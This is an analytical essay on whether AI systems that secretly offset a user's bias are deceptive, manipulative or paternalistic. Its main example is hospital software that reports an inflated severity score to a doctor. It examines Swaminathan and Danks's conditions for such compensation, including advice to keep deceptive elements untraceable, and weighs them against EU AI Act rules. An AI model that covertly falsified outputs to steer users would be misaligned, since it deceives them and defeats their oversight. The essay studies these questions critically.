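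The doctor who distrusts the software is a harder case, because she is right about the patient but wrong about what the software found. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker does not believe and intends the listener to believe, or at least to think that the speaker believes. The second possibility fits this doctor, who discounts the reported score but takes it to be the software's actual estimate. Her false belief also affects her decision, because if she learned that the estimate was 6, she would subtract two points for its supposed exaggeration and send the patient home.

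Dworkin locates the wrong of lying in the misuse of assertion, whose function is to give evidence of what the speaker takes to be true. A severity score has no other function, so the hospital misuses it by reporting the 8, even when the doctor ends up believing the right number. A defender of the 8 could say that this doctor cares much more about being right about her patient than about the software. She probably does, and this makes deceiving her less serious than deceiving the reluctant doctor.

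It helps to separate these cases by asking whether the adjustment would still work if the user knew everything. It would for the doctor with the old scale, who would go on reading an 8 as a 6, but it would probably fail for the other two doctors. By the same test, the car that brakes early for a slow driver does not deceive him, because it stops in time whether or not he knows about the adjustment.

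Compensating through actions rather than statements can still be deceptive. Dworkin mentions someone who replaces a spouse's sleeping pills with cough medicine to keep her from harming herself, which is deception without a false statement. A hospital system would do something similar if it let the doctor press "discharge" and then kept the patient in bed without telling the doctor. The driver's case is also less clear if the manufacturer keeps quiet so that he won't find out how late he brakes. According to the abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying (2008), philosophers disagree about whether deception must aim at creating false beliefs or can include keeping people from true ones.

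### Manipulation

Swaminathan and Danks concede in their October paper that compensation works by "(indirectly) manipulating the human". They don't define manipulation, which covers a wide range of conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places it between rational persuasion and coercion, and its examples include guilt trips, nagging and exaggerating the advantages of an option.

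In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote that manipulation is hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influencing someone in a way that she isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The doctor sees the 8, but she can't see that the software raised it or what the original number was, so the reported 8 is manipulation on this account. Swaminathan recommends in the thesis that deceptive elements stay subtle, so that users can't trace them back to the system.

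Disclosure can remove the charge only if the hospital discloses enough. If the hospital tells its doctors that it "may adjust scores to improve patient care", a doctor knows about the practice but cannot tell whether this 8 is an adjusted score, so the influence on her decision is still largely hidden. If the screen shows, "Our estimate is 6. We show 8 because you usually take off two points," nothing is hidden. But that message is open correction, because it gives her the honest estimate and warns her about her habit, and the 8 only adds confusion.

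Some influences still work when people know about them. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for the effect defaults usually have. Defaults work because people tend to leave things as they are, and they can do that even when they know about the default. The 8 usually works only if the doctor is mistaken about something, so the study is only weak evidence that a disclosed adjustment would work.

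Other accounts hold that manipulation bypasses the person's reason. Taken literally, this would cover an imaginary subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking. It would not cover the 8, because the doctor reads the number, compares it with what she knows and applies the hospital's threshold. The problem is that her reasoning starts from a false premise.

More recent accounts deal with this better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The reluctant doctor has good reason to admit a patient at 6, but she admits him because she thinks he is at 8. Telling her the estimate and her own record would give her the real reason, which she could then act on or not.

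*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account of manipulation, though it later rejects it. On this account, manipulators try to make someone violate what they themselves take to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. Whether showing the 8 is manipulative therefore again depends on which doctor sees it. The developers think the right belief about this patient is that he is at 6, so they trick the reluctant doctor about the patient. They trick the doctor who distrusts the software only about the software's estimate, and they don't trick the doctor with the old scale.

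Michael Klenk focuses on the sender rather than the message. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's summary of his 2022 view, manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to do what they want. This description fits some ways of training software well. Training that rewards only correct admissions favours whichever message produces them, whether or not it shows the doctor why the patient needs a bed. A penalty for false reports would partly meet Klenk's concern, because the developer would then be considering at least whether the message is true.

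On this view, disclosing an adjustment isn't always enough to avoid manipulation. A developer might test a hundred explanations for the adjusted score and keep the one that makes doctors comply most often, without checking whether it helps them understand anything. Even if that explanation is true, the developer has shown the same indifference. An open warning could also be manipulative in Klenk's sense if the developer chose it only because it raises admissions. It would not be manipulative if it listed the doctor's past errors because they bear on the case.

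Open correction can also manipulate people by pressuring them. Nagging and peer pressure are rarely hidden, which is a serious problem for the view that all manipulation is hidden. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his physician will be upset if he doesn't. Hospital software could put similar pressure on a doctor by telling her, each time she rejects a warning, that her supervisor will see the rejection. A hospital that objects to the 8 because it is manipulative should therefore examine its warnings just as closely.

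What the doctor wants also matters. Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and against the person's presumed will. The surgeon who likes interesting operations would object to software that understates severity to stop her operating, so the software's influence clearly meets both conditions. The 8 given to the emergency doctor is less clearly manipulative by this test, because she wants the right patients admitted.

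A technique for slowing traffic is a good example for defenders of compensation. Dworkin reports that the lane lines on some sharp bends are closer together than usual, so drivers think they are going faster than they are and slow down. The lines offset a predictable error by giving drivers a false impression, and it is hard to feel wronged by that. Anyone who finds the reported 8 outrageous should be able to explain how it differs from the lane lines.

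Part of the explanation is that the painted lines aren't a measurement, and the driver can still read her true speed on the speedometer. A closer parallel would be a car whose speedometer read 10 kilometres an hour too high whenever a bend was coming. Many drivers might accept even that if the manufacturer told them about it, but a driver who discovered it herself would have good reason to doubt the car's other instruments, such as the fuel gauge.

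Asking people whether the 8 feels manipulative may not settle the matter. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, which Dworkin cites, people on the left generally supported a nudge when the example was a liberal cause and opposed it when the example was a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. Answers to a survey about adjusted scores could likewise reflect whether people want the patient admitted.

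An AI system that compensates for a person's bias through its own actions usually isn't manipulating her, because almost every account of manipulation requires changing what a person thinks in order to change what she does. A car that brakes early doesn't get the driver to decide anything, and a hospital system that books a next-morning check leaves the doctor's decision and her reasons unchanged.

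### Paternalism

Dworkin proposes three conditions for acting paternalistically towards someone:

- The act interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
- She has not consented to it.
- The person interfering does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

An assistant that secretly raises the difficulty ratings of walks for a hiker who underrates them meets all three conditions for paternalism. It lies to her, which Dworkin counts as a clear case of interference, and it does so without her consent and for her own good. Reporting an 8 to the doctor meets the first two conditions but apparently not the third, because the purpose is to get the patient a bed. Swaminathan and Danks are therefore right that, on the standard account, compensating for a doctor's bias to help her patient is not paternalistic towards the doctor. Dworkin similarly doesn't count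 nudges that benefit other people as paternalistic, such as encouraging building managers to install lifts with braille buttons.

Swaminathan's thesis is less consistent. In the fourth chapter, she says that an AI system's compensation is a form of paternalism because it subjects people to interventions they don't want. In the fifth, she calls her framework "fundamentally non-paternalistic". She considers only what happens to the user in the earlier passage, but considers who benefits in the later one. By Dworkin's conditions, compensation is paternalistic in the hiker's case but not in the emergency doctor's.

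But according to the sixth chapter, compensation is intended to make the user a better decision-maker. If so, the hospital is also acting for the doctor's good, and the 8 would be paternalistic without the word "only" in Dworkin's third condition. Dworkin asks whether that word is too strong, since people often interfere for several reasons. The hospital could most simply avoid this problem by dropping the claim that the 8 improves the doctor's decisions, which is doubtful anyway.

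Suppose a patient whose real score is 6 would rather go home, even knowing how ill he is. The doctor tells him in good faith that his score is 8, and he agrees to stay. If the hospital raised the score for his own good, it interfered with his choice without his consent, which is paternalism. His agreement to stay is also in doubt because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. Swaminathan says that her framework enhances patients' autonomy, but it cannot do so for this man unless someone tells him his real score.

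Dworkin's distinction between pure and impure paternalism supports the same conclusion. Banning cigarette manufacture restricts the manufacturers, but it is still paternalistic if the aim is to protect smokers who know and accept the risk. Stopping a factory from polluting the air is not paternalistic, because its neighbours never agreed to breathe the smoke. A patient whose doctor misreads his score is like the neighbours. But if he understands the risk and wants to go home, he is more like the smokers, and misleading his doctor to keep him in hospital is indirect paternalism.

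A critic could also reject the third condition. On a broader definition, the hospital is paternalistic whenever it substitutes its own judgement for the doctor's on a matter that is properly hers to decide, whoever benefits. Unlike the standard account, this definition captures part of what people resent in paternalism, which is the suggestion that they are not fit to hear the reasons and choose. The doctor may resent that suggestion just as much when the secret adjustment was made for somebody else's sake.

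Under the broader definition, the answer depends on which decisions are properly hers. The hospital set the rule that anyone at 5 or above gets a bed, so she has no authority to apply a threshold of 7 instead. But the hospital does employ her to judge how ill patients are. If her low ratings reflect what she sees at the bedside, secretly overriding them intrudes on her judgement. If she has only misread the scale, the intrusion is much smaller, because she isn't entitled to have her misreading of 6 as 4 protected.

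*Internal and External Paternalism* offers a definition that lies between the two. It counts interference with someone's decision-making or her liberty as paternalism, but only if the interference is for her own good. The definition would therefore cover an adjusted difficulty rating that left every trail open to the hiker, but not one that protected only other people.

Epistemic paternalism, a related idea, means interfering with the information someone receives, without consulting her, so that she reaches more accurate conclusions. Courts often keep a defendant's past convictions from the jury, partly because jurors might give them too much weight. The designer who leaves the single recommended flight path off a pilot's display does something similar. The court and the designer both withhold something true so that people will judge better, and can do so under a public rule.

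The reported 8 fits this description for the doctor who distrusts the software, because it leads her to a more accurate belief about the patient. It does not fit for the reluctant doctor, whose belief was already accurate before the software inflated the score. The hospital also adds a falsehood, whereas the court and the designer of the pilot's display leave something out. A defence of epistemic paternalism based on examples of withholding would therefore not automatically cover the reported 8.

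Even people who accept some paternalism may prefer correction. Dworkin explains soft paternalism with John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge and can't be warned because he doesn't understand the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but would then let him cross if he still wanted to. An assistant that can tell the hiker she is misreading the ratings faces no such barrier. Once it has told her, a soft paternalist would let her choose her own trail.

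### A reason or a prohibition

A strict Kantian would say that if compensation involves lying, that alone makes it wrong. Dworkin notes that Kantian views often forbid lying even to prevent people from harming others. Such a view would rule out the 8 however ill the patient was.

Few philosophers treat manipulation as absolutely wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he would have to let the bomb explode. The entry also describes two moderate views. Manipulation may be wrong pro tanto, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it, or wrong prima facie, meaning that it is presumed wrong but some situations remove that presumption altogether.

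These views have different consequences for the hospital. If the patient's need removes the presumption, there is nothing wrong with the 8, and the hospital has no moral reason to look for an honest alternative. If the wrong is only outweighed, the hospital should still prefer a warning that would work just as well. Swaminathan speaks of prima facie duties that weightier considerations can override, but her requirement to use as little deception as possible makes sense only if each bit of deception still counts against the act. So she is better understood as holding the pro tanto view, which seems more plausible here. Misdirection in a card game needs no excuse because everyone agreed to play, but the doctor made no such agreement.

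The 8 serves the doctor's own aims, but that doesn't remove the objection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend probably acts rightly on balance, and may even protect the woman's autonomy in the long run, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulating her. The emergency doctor is in a similar position when the software helps her admit the patients she wants to admit.

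The three charges should not simply be added together. The 8 is deceptive because the doctor doesn't know what the software found, which is also largely why it is manipulative and much of why it interferes with her autonomy. A critic who treats these as three separate objections may be counting one fact three times. The surgeon has a further complaint because the software works against what she wants, and the hiker has one because the risk was hers to take.

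## Conditions under which compensation would be justified

If reporting an 8 wrongs the doctor but a patient's need can outweigh that wrong, the hospital has to know when it does. In their October 2024 paper, Swaminathan and Danks hold that a developer may build in compensation when five conditions hold:

1. There is evidence that the user's bias harms the affected person.
2. There is a justified belief that a reasonable affected person would consent.
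3. The team goal is achievable and has significantly more moral weight than the user's personal goal.
4. The system compensates as little as it can while still reaching the team goal.
5. The system actively reduces the side effects.

The list has changed since 2023. The first condition then required only a justified belief about harm, and the third did not mention moral weight. The second required that the particular person would consent, while the newer wording requires that a reasonable person in his place would. Neither version requires anyone to ask him. The older wording better protects a patient who refuses hospital care for religious reasons, because he would not agree to a false score that gets him admitted, even if most reasonable patients would.

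In 2023, Swaminathan and Danks called their conditions necessary and sufficient, which meant compensation was wrong if it failed any of them. They now claim only that the conditions are sufficient. The new claim is more accurate, because a woman can let her own assistant offset her habits even if they have harmed no one else. But it also makes the list a weaker safeguard, since a hospital that fails the fourth condition can reply that it never had to meet it.

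### Who judges the evidence

In her thesis, Swaminathan asks for "cogent proof" of harm, drawn from the user's history and the records of earlier patients. She leaves the developer, who sells the software, to judge whether the evidence meets this standard. The doctor can't challenge that evidence without knowing about it.

The proof may also take a long time to collect. Suppose a doctor's readings vary around her average with a standard deviation of two points. To estimate her average bias to within half a point, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 62 patients whose true severity later became known. To check just as precisely whether she underrates severity in an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of her patients, the developer needs about 620 patients in total.

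If a hospital tests 200 unbiased doctors and accepts a 5% risk of error for each, it will wrongly flag about ten of them by chance. Some of those ten will check their records and object if the hospital warns them, but none can object if it secretly adjusts their scores. A hospital committee could review the evidence in place of the developer, but it would need to hear from the doctor or from someone who speaks for her.

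### Whose consent counts

Swaminathan gives two signs that a patient would consent to a proposed action: it fits the preferences he has stated, and its risk is minimal and within the range he has accepted before. Both signs concern the patient's treatment. Agreeing once to a night under observation shows that he will accept a hospital stay, but not that he wants the hospital to mislead his doctor.

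His answer would also depend on the alternatives. He would choose a false score over going home ill, but he would probably prefer to see a different doctor if he could. His hypothetical consent therefore supports deception only when the hospital has no honest way to get him the same care, which the fourth condition already requires.

People normally rely on hypothetical consent when they can't ask, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient. A hospital can often ask a patient about compensation. In their April 2024 paper, Swaminathan and Danks proposed a more rigorous consent process for more consequential decisions, but a patient who formally agreed would have to keep the compensation secret from his doctor. In the October version, they acknowledge that asking for consent may undo the benefit. That is a practical reason not to ask the patient, but the hospital still wouldn't have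 his permission if it only guessed his answer.

Even the patient's actual consent would not justify the hospital in deceiving the doctor. A defender could argue that she receives the score only so that she can help patients, and so has no claim to an honest score when a false one helps them more. That argument is too broad, because it would permit any lie to her that improved care. A defender could also argue that she has forfeited her claim by acting wrongly, which is plausible for a clinician who knowingly discriminates but not for one who misreads a scale.

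Compensation should also require that the user would accept the adjustment if she considered it calmly beforehand. The emergency doctor might well accept it. The surgeon who likes interesting operations would not, so the hospital would have to justify overriding her as well as deceiving her.

### Who ranks the goals

Compensating for a user's bias requires someone to decide that the team's goal outweighs the user's. When a clinician knowingly gives some patients worse care because of their race, legislators have already made that decision by banning discrimination. But nobody has settled how much a patient's fear of surgery should count, so a developer who ranked the goals in that case would be imposing its own view. A hospital could allow compensation only where a law or published professional rule already ranks the two goals. Doctors could then dispute the rule, even if they didn't know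 whose scores the hospital adjusted.

Read literally, the third condition excludes the emergency doctor. She has the same goal as the hospital, so the hospital's goal can't matter significantly more than hers. Swaminathan and Danks presumably don't intend this, since her case is easier to defend than the surgeon's. For someone who only misreads a number, a better test would be whether the adjustment serves her own goal.

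### Whether minimal deception leaves any cases

In the April paper, Swaminathan and Danks say that a system should choose an honest method if it finds an effective one. The choice depends heavily on what counts as effective. Suppose adjusted scores would prevent 200 errors a month, and a warning would prevent 150 of them. If an honest method has to match deception to be effective, the hospital may deceive her to protect the other 50 patients. But it could also ask a second doctor to see those 50, which is fewer than two a day.

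Meeting the first condition makes the fourth harder to meet. Reports about biased colleagues may fail because they rest on little more than an impression, but a developer who meets the first condition has a record of decisions and outcomes. Stronger evidence for compensating also makes an open complaint more likely to succeed.

The fourth condition permits deception in some emergencies. Suppose a doctor working alone on an oil platform has ignored repeated warnings about her habit. A patient needs a helicopter within the hour, and the radio is down. An inflated score may be the only way to get her to send for help once the radio works again. But if the company knew about her habit beforehand, it could have sent someone else or let the crew call the helicopter. The condition therefore rules out nearly all standing policies of deception, because anyone who plans a policy has time to arrange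 an honest alternative.

The condition also limits each adjustment to the smallest that works, which can hide differences between patients. The emergency doctor admits patients with a reported score of at least 7, so the software would raise scores of 5 and 6 to 7 and leave a 7 unchanged. If only one bed is free, the doctor can't tell which of the three patients needs it most. Adding two points to every score would be a bigger deception, but it would keep the patients in order.

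The fifth condition, reducing side effects, makes secrecy harder. To protect a specialist who later reads the patient's record, the hospital should store the honest score of 6 there, where the doctor may find it. This conflicts with Swaminathan's advice to keep deceptive elements untraceable. Everyone the hospital protects from the false score could also reveal that it is false.

### Defending the output in court

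Swaminathan and Danks suggest that the system check the last two conditions by analysing whether it could defend its output to a reasonable audience, such as a professional association or a court. This is a useful question for a developer, but a poor test for the system to run on itself, because the software that produced the false score would also produce the argument for it, and nobody would argue the doctor's side.

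Secret compensation in a single emergency might be defensible at a real hearing. The company could explain afterwards that the doctor on the platform had ignored its warnings and that nobody else could call for help. A hospital would find a standing policy harder to defend, because it would have to justify the policy to a professional body whose members include the doctors it deceives, and a public hearing would reveal the deception to all of them.

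A policy can therefore pass this test repeatedly only if it still works once people know about it. Doctors could still agree to let the hospital keep individual adjustments private, just as participants in a placebo trial agree that they may receive an inactive pill without learning who gets one.

### Five cases

Whether compensation is justified for the emergency doctor depends on the fourth condition. The hospital has evidence of her habit, and the patients at 5 and 6 would want a bed, but the hospital must first try warnings and second opinions. The same condition rules out quiet compensation for a clinician who knowingly discriminates, because the hospital can take her off the affected cases. Adjusting her scores might get her patients the right treatment, but it would leave them with someone who may also dismiss their pain or rush their examinations.

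When a judge uses a risk score, whether the software may compensate for his bias depends on consent. A defendant would agree to a lower score if the judge treats defendants as two points more dangerous than they are, but not to a higher score if the judge is too lenient. Suppose a court has five judges who are two points too harsh and five who are two points too lenient. If the software compensates only where defendants would consent, the court goes from being right on average to treating defendants as one point less dangerous than they are. Future victims are also affected and would give the opposite answers, but the second condition doesn't specify whose consent counts.

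The thesis considers a hard case, a politician who uses AI software to analyse policy and shares his voters' biases. Swaminathan concludes that the software must respect the preferences of the people his decisions affect, even when those preferences are objectively mistaken. The need for consent therefore rules out compensation. But she treats the community as if it had a single view, although it includes the people whom a biased law would harm, and they might welcome the deception.

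The word "reasonable" could also let almost any interference pass the second condition. The voters would refuse to let software mislead their representative, but a developer could claim that reasonable voters, free of the bias, would agree. Swaminathan's conclusion is safer than her wording because she goes by what the voters actually want. The software could still show the politician honest evidence of whom his law would harm.

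The driver whose car brakes early for him is an easier case. The car gives him no false information, and pedestrians would want it to stop in time. The fifth condition matters most here, because he may borrow a car without the feature and stop ten metres later than he would in his own. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by telling him how late he usually brakes.

Finally, a person may ask in advance for a system to offset her own bias. Swaminathan accepts that a judge may use AI in this way for decisions about his own life. Consent justifies compensation here too, but it is actual consent, given by the person whom the system might mislead. The remaining difficulty is what the system should do if she changes her mind. Suppose a hiker asks her assistant to raise every difficulty rating by two points, then asks at the start of a trail for the real rating. The assistant should give it to her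 unless she has clearly told it in advance to refuse.

### Compensation that people agree to

How well compensation works after disclosure depends on what the hospital discloses. It can tell the doctor that it adjusts scores, in which direction, and by how much. Suppose she again sees 1,000 patients, spread evenly over the scores, and the software adds two points where the scale allows. She takes off her usual two points, plus any inflation she knows about or suspects.

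| What the hospital tells her | She takes off | Patients she wrongly sends home |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| It may adjust scores | 2 | 0 |
| It raises scores, and she guesses by one point | 3 | 100 |
| It raises scores by two points | 4 | 200 |
| It raises scores by two points to offset her habit, and she agrees to leave the allowance to the software | 2 | 0 |

The vague notice preserves the benefit of the adjustment because she can't use it to undo the adjustment. The exact figure removes the benefit unless she also accepts the reason for the adjustment, and even then she needs the adjustment only if she keeps slipping back into her habit. For example, someone who is always late may set her clock ten minutes fast, although she may soon start subtracting the ten minutes.

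A notice can also preserve the benefit only because people don't apply it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, fewer than one in four participants in the persuasion conditions reported noticing any bias. Labelling the sponsored products improved detection only modestly, and many people still couldn't identify which products the system was promoting. Shopping is very different from medicine, but a hospital shouldn't treat a notice as consent until it has checked that doctors understand what the notice means for the score they are reading.

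The hospital could seek agreement from its doctors as a group, from each doctor, or for each patient. Suppose the group agrees that the software may add two points for any doctor with a proven habit of reading scores too low, without saying whose scores it adjusts. If this applies to one doctor in ten, scores are inflated by only 0.2 points on average, so a doctor who knows only this has little reason to change how she reads them. The adjustments would keep most of their benefit, and the doctors they might mislead would have agreed to the policy.

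Even with this agreement, a majority can't consent for a colleague who voted against the policy, and a new doctor may sign because she needs the job. Individual agreement deals with both problems if each doctor can refuse without penalty and withdraw later. But the doctors most likely to refuse are those who reject the team goal, and the case for hidden compensation is strongest for them. The hospital would have to address their biases openly, for example by having a colleague share in making their decisions.

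Asking the doctor to agree to the adjustment for each patient would give her the most control. The screen could show the adjusted score with a button that reveals the original. If she trusted the arrangement, she could ignore the button when tired and press it only when she doubted a particular score. The hospital would lose some of the benefit of the adjustment each time she misread the original, but she would never have to act on a score she couldn't trace.

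### What EU law permits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has prohibited certain manipulative practices since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the prohibition on manipulation and deception into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
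- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

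The reported 8 probably meets the first three conditions, because the hospital uses the software, the software gives the doctor false information, and she admits a patient she would otherwise have sent home. But the prohibition also requires significant harm, so it usually wouldn't apply when the patient benefits. If the false score leads the doctor to keep a healthier patient in overnight, the harm is probably still too small, since the European Commission treats temporary discomfort as minor. Understating severity to restrain the surgeon is riskier, because a patient could miss an operation he needs.

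The prohibition can apply even if the developer intended no harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that is meant to support healthy living but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them into dangerous exercise. The prohibition can also cover deceptive techniques that a system learns through reinforcement learning because they improve its performance, so a developer can't defend harmful compensation by pointing out that the software learned it by itself.

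The guidelines are more favourable to compensation that people agree to. According to the Commission, a language-learning system can use subliminal techniques without being manipulative if it operates transparently and the user freely gives informed consent. The hiker who asks for higher ratings is in much the same position. A practice that Article 5 does not prohibit can still break other laws, such as data protection law, which matters for software that builds a profile of a doctor's errors.

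Article 14 concerns human oversight of high-risk systems, which under the Act include those used for emergency patient triage. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article as requiring that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A defender of the 8 could argue that it serves this aim, but the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires a provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. A doctor can't do this with scores that the software has secretly changed.

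The article takes the same approach to automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it in themselves, which is a form of open correction. The provider has some flexibility because it must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". A hospital might also assign oversight to a supervisor who can see both scores, though the doctor would then be acting on a number that only her supervisor could interpret.

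These oversight duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The prohibition in Article 5 remains in force. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Omnibus also adds prohibitions from 2 December 2026, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not cover. These new prohibitions concern AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect a hospital that adjusts its scores.
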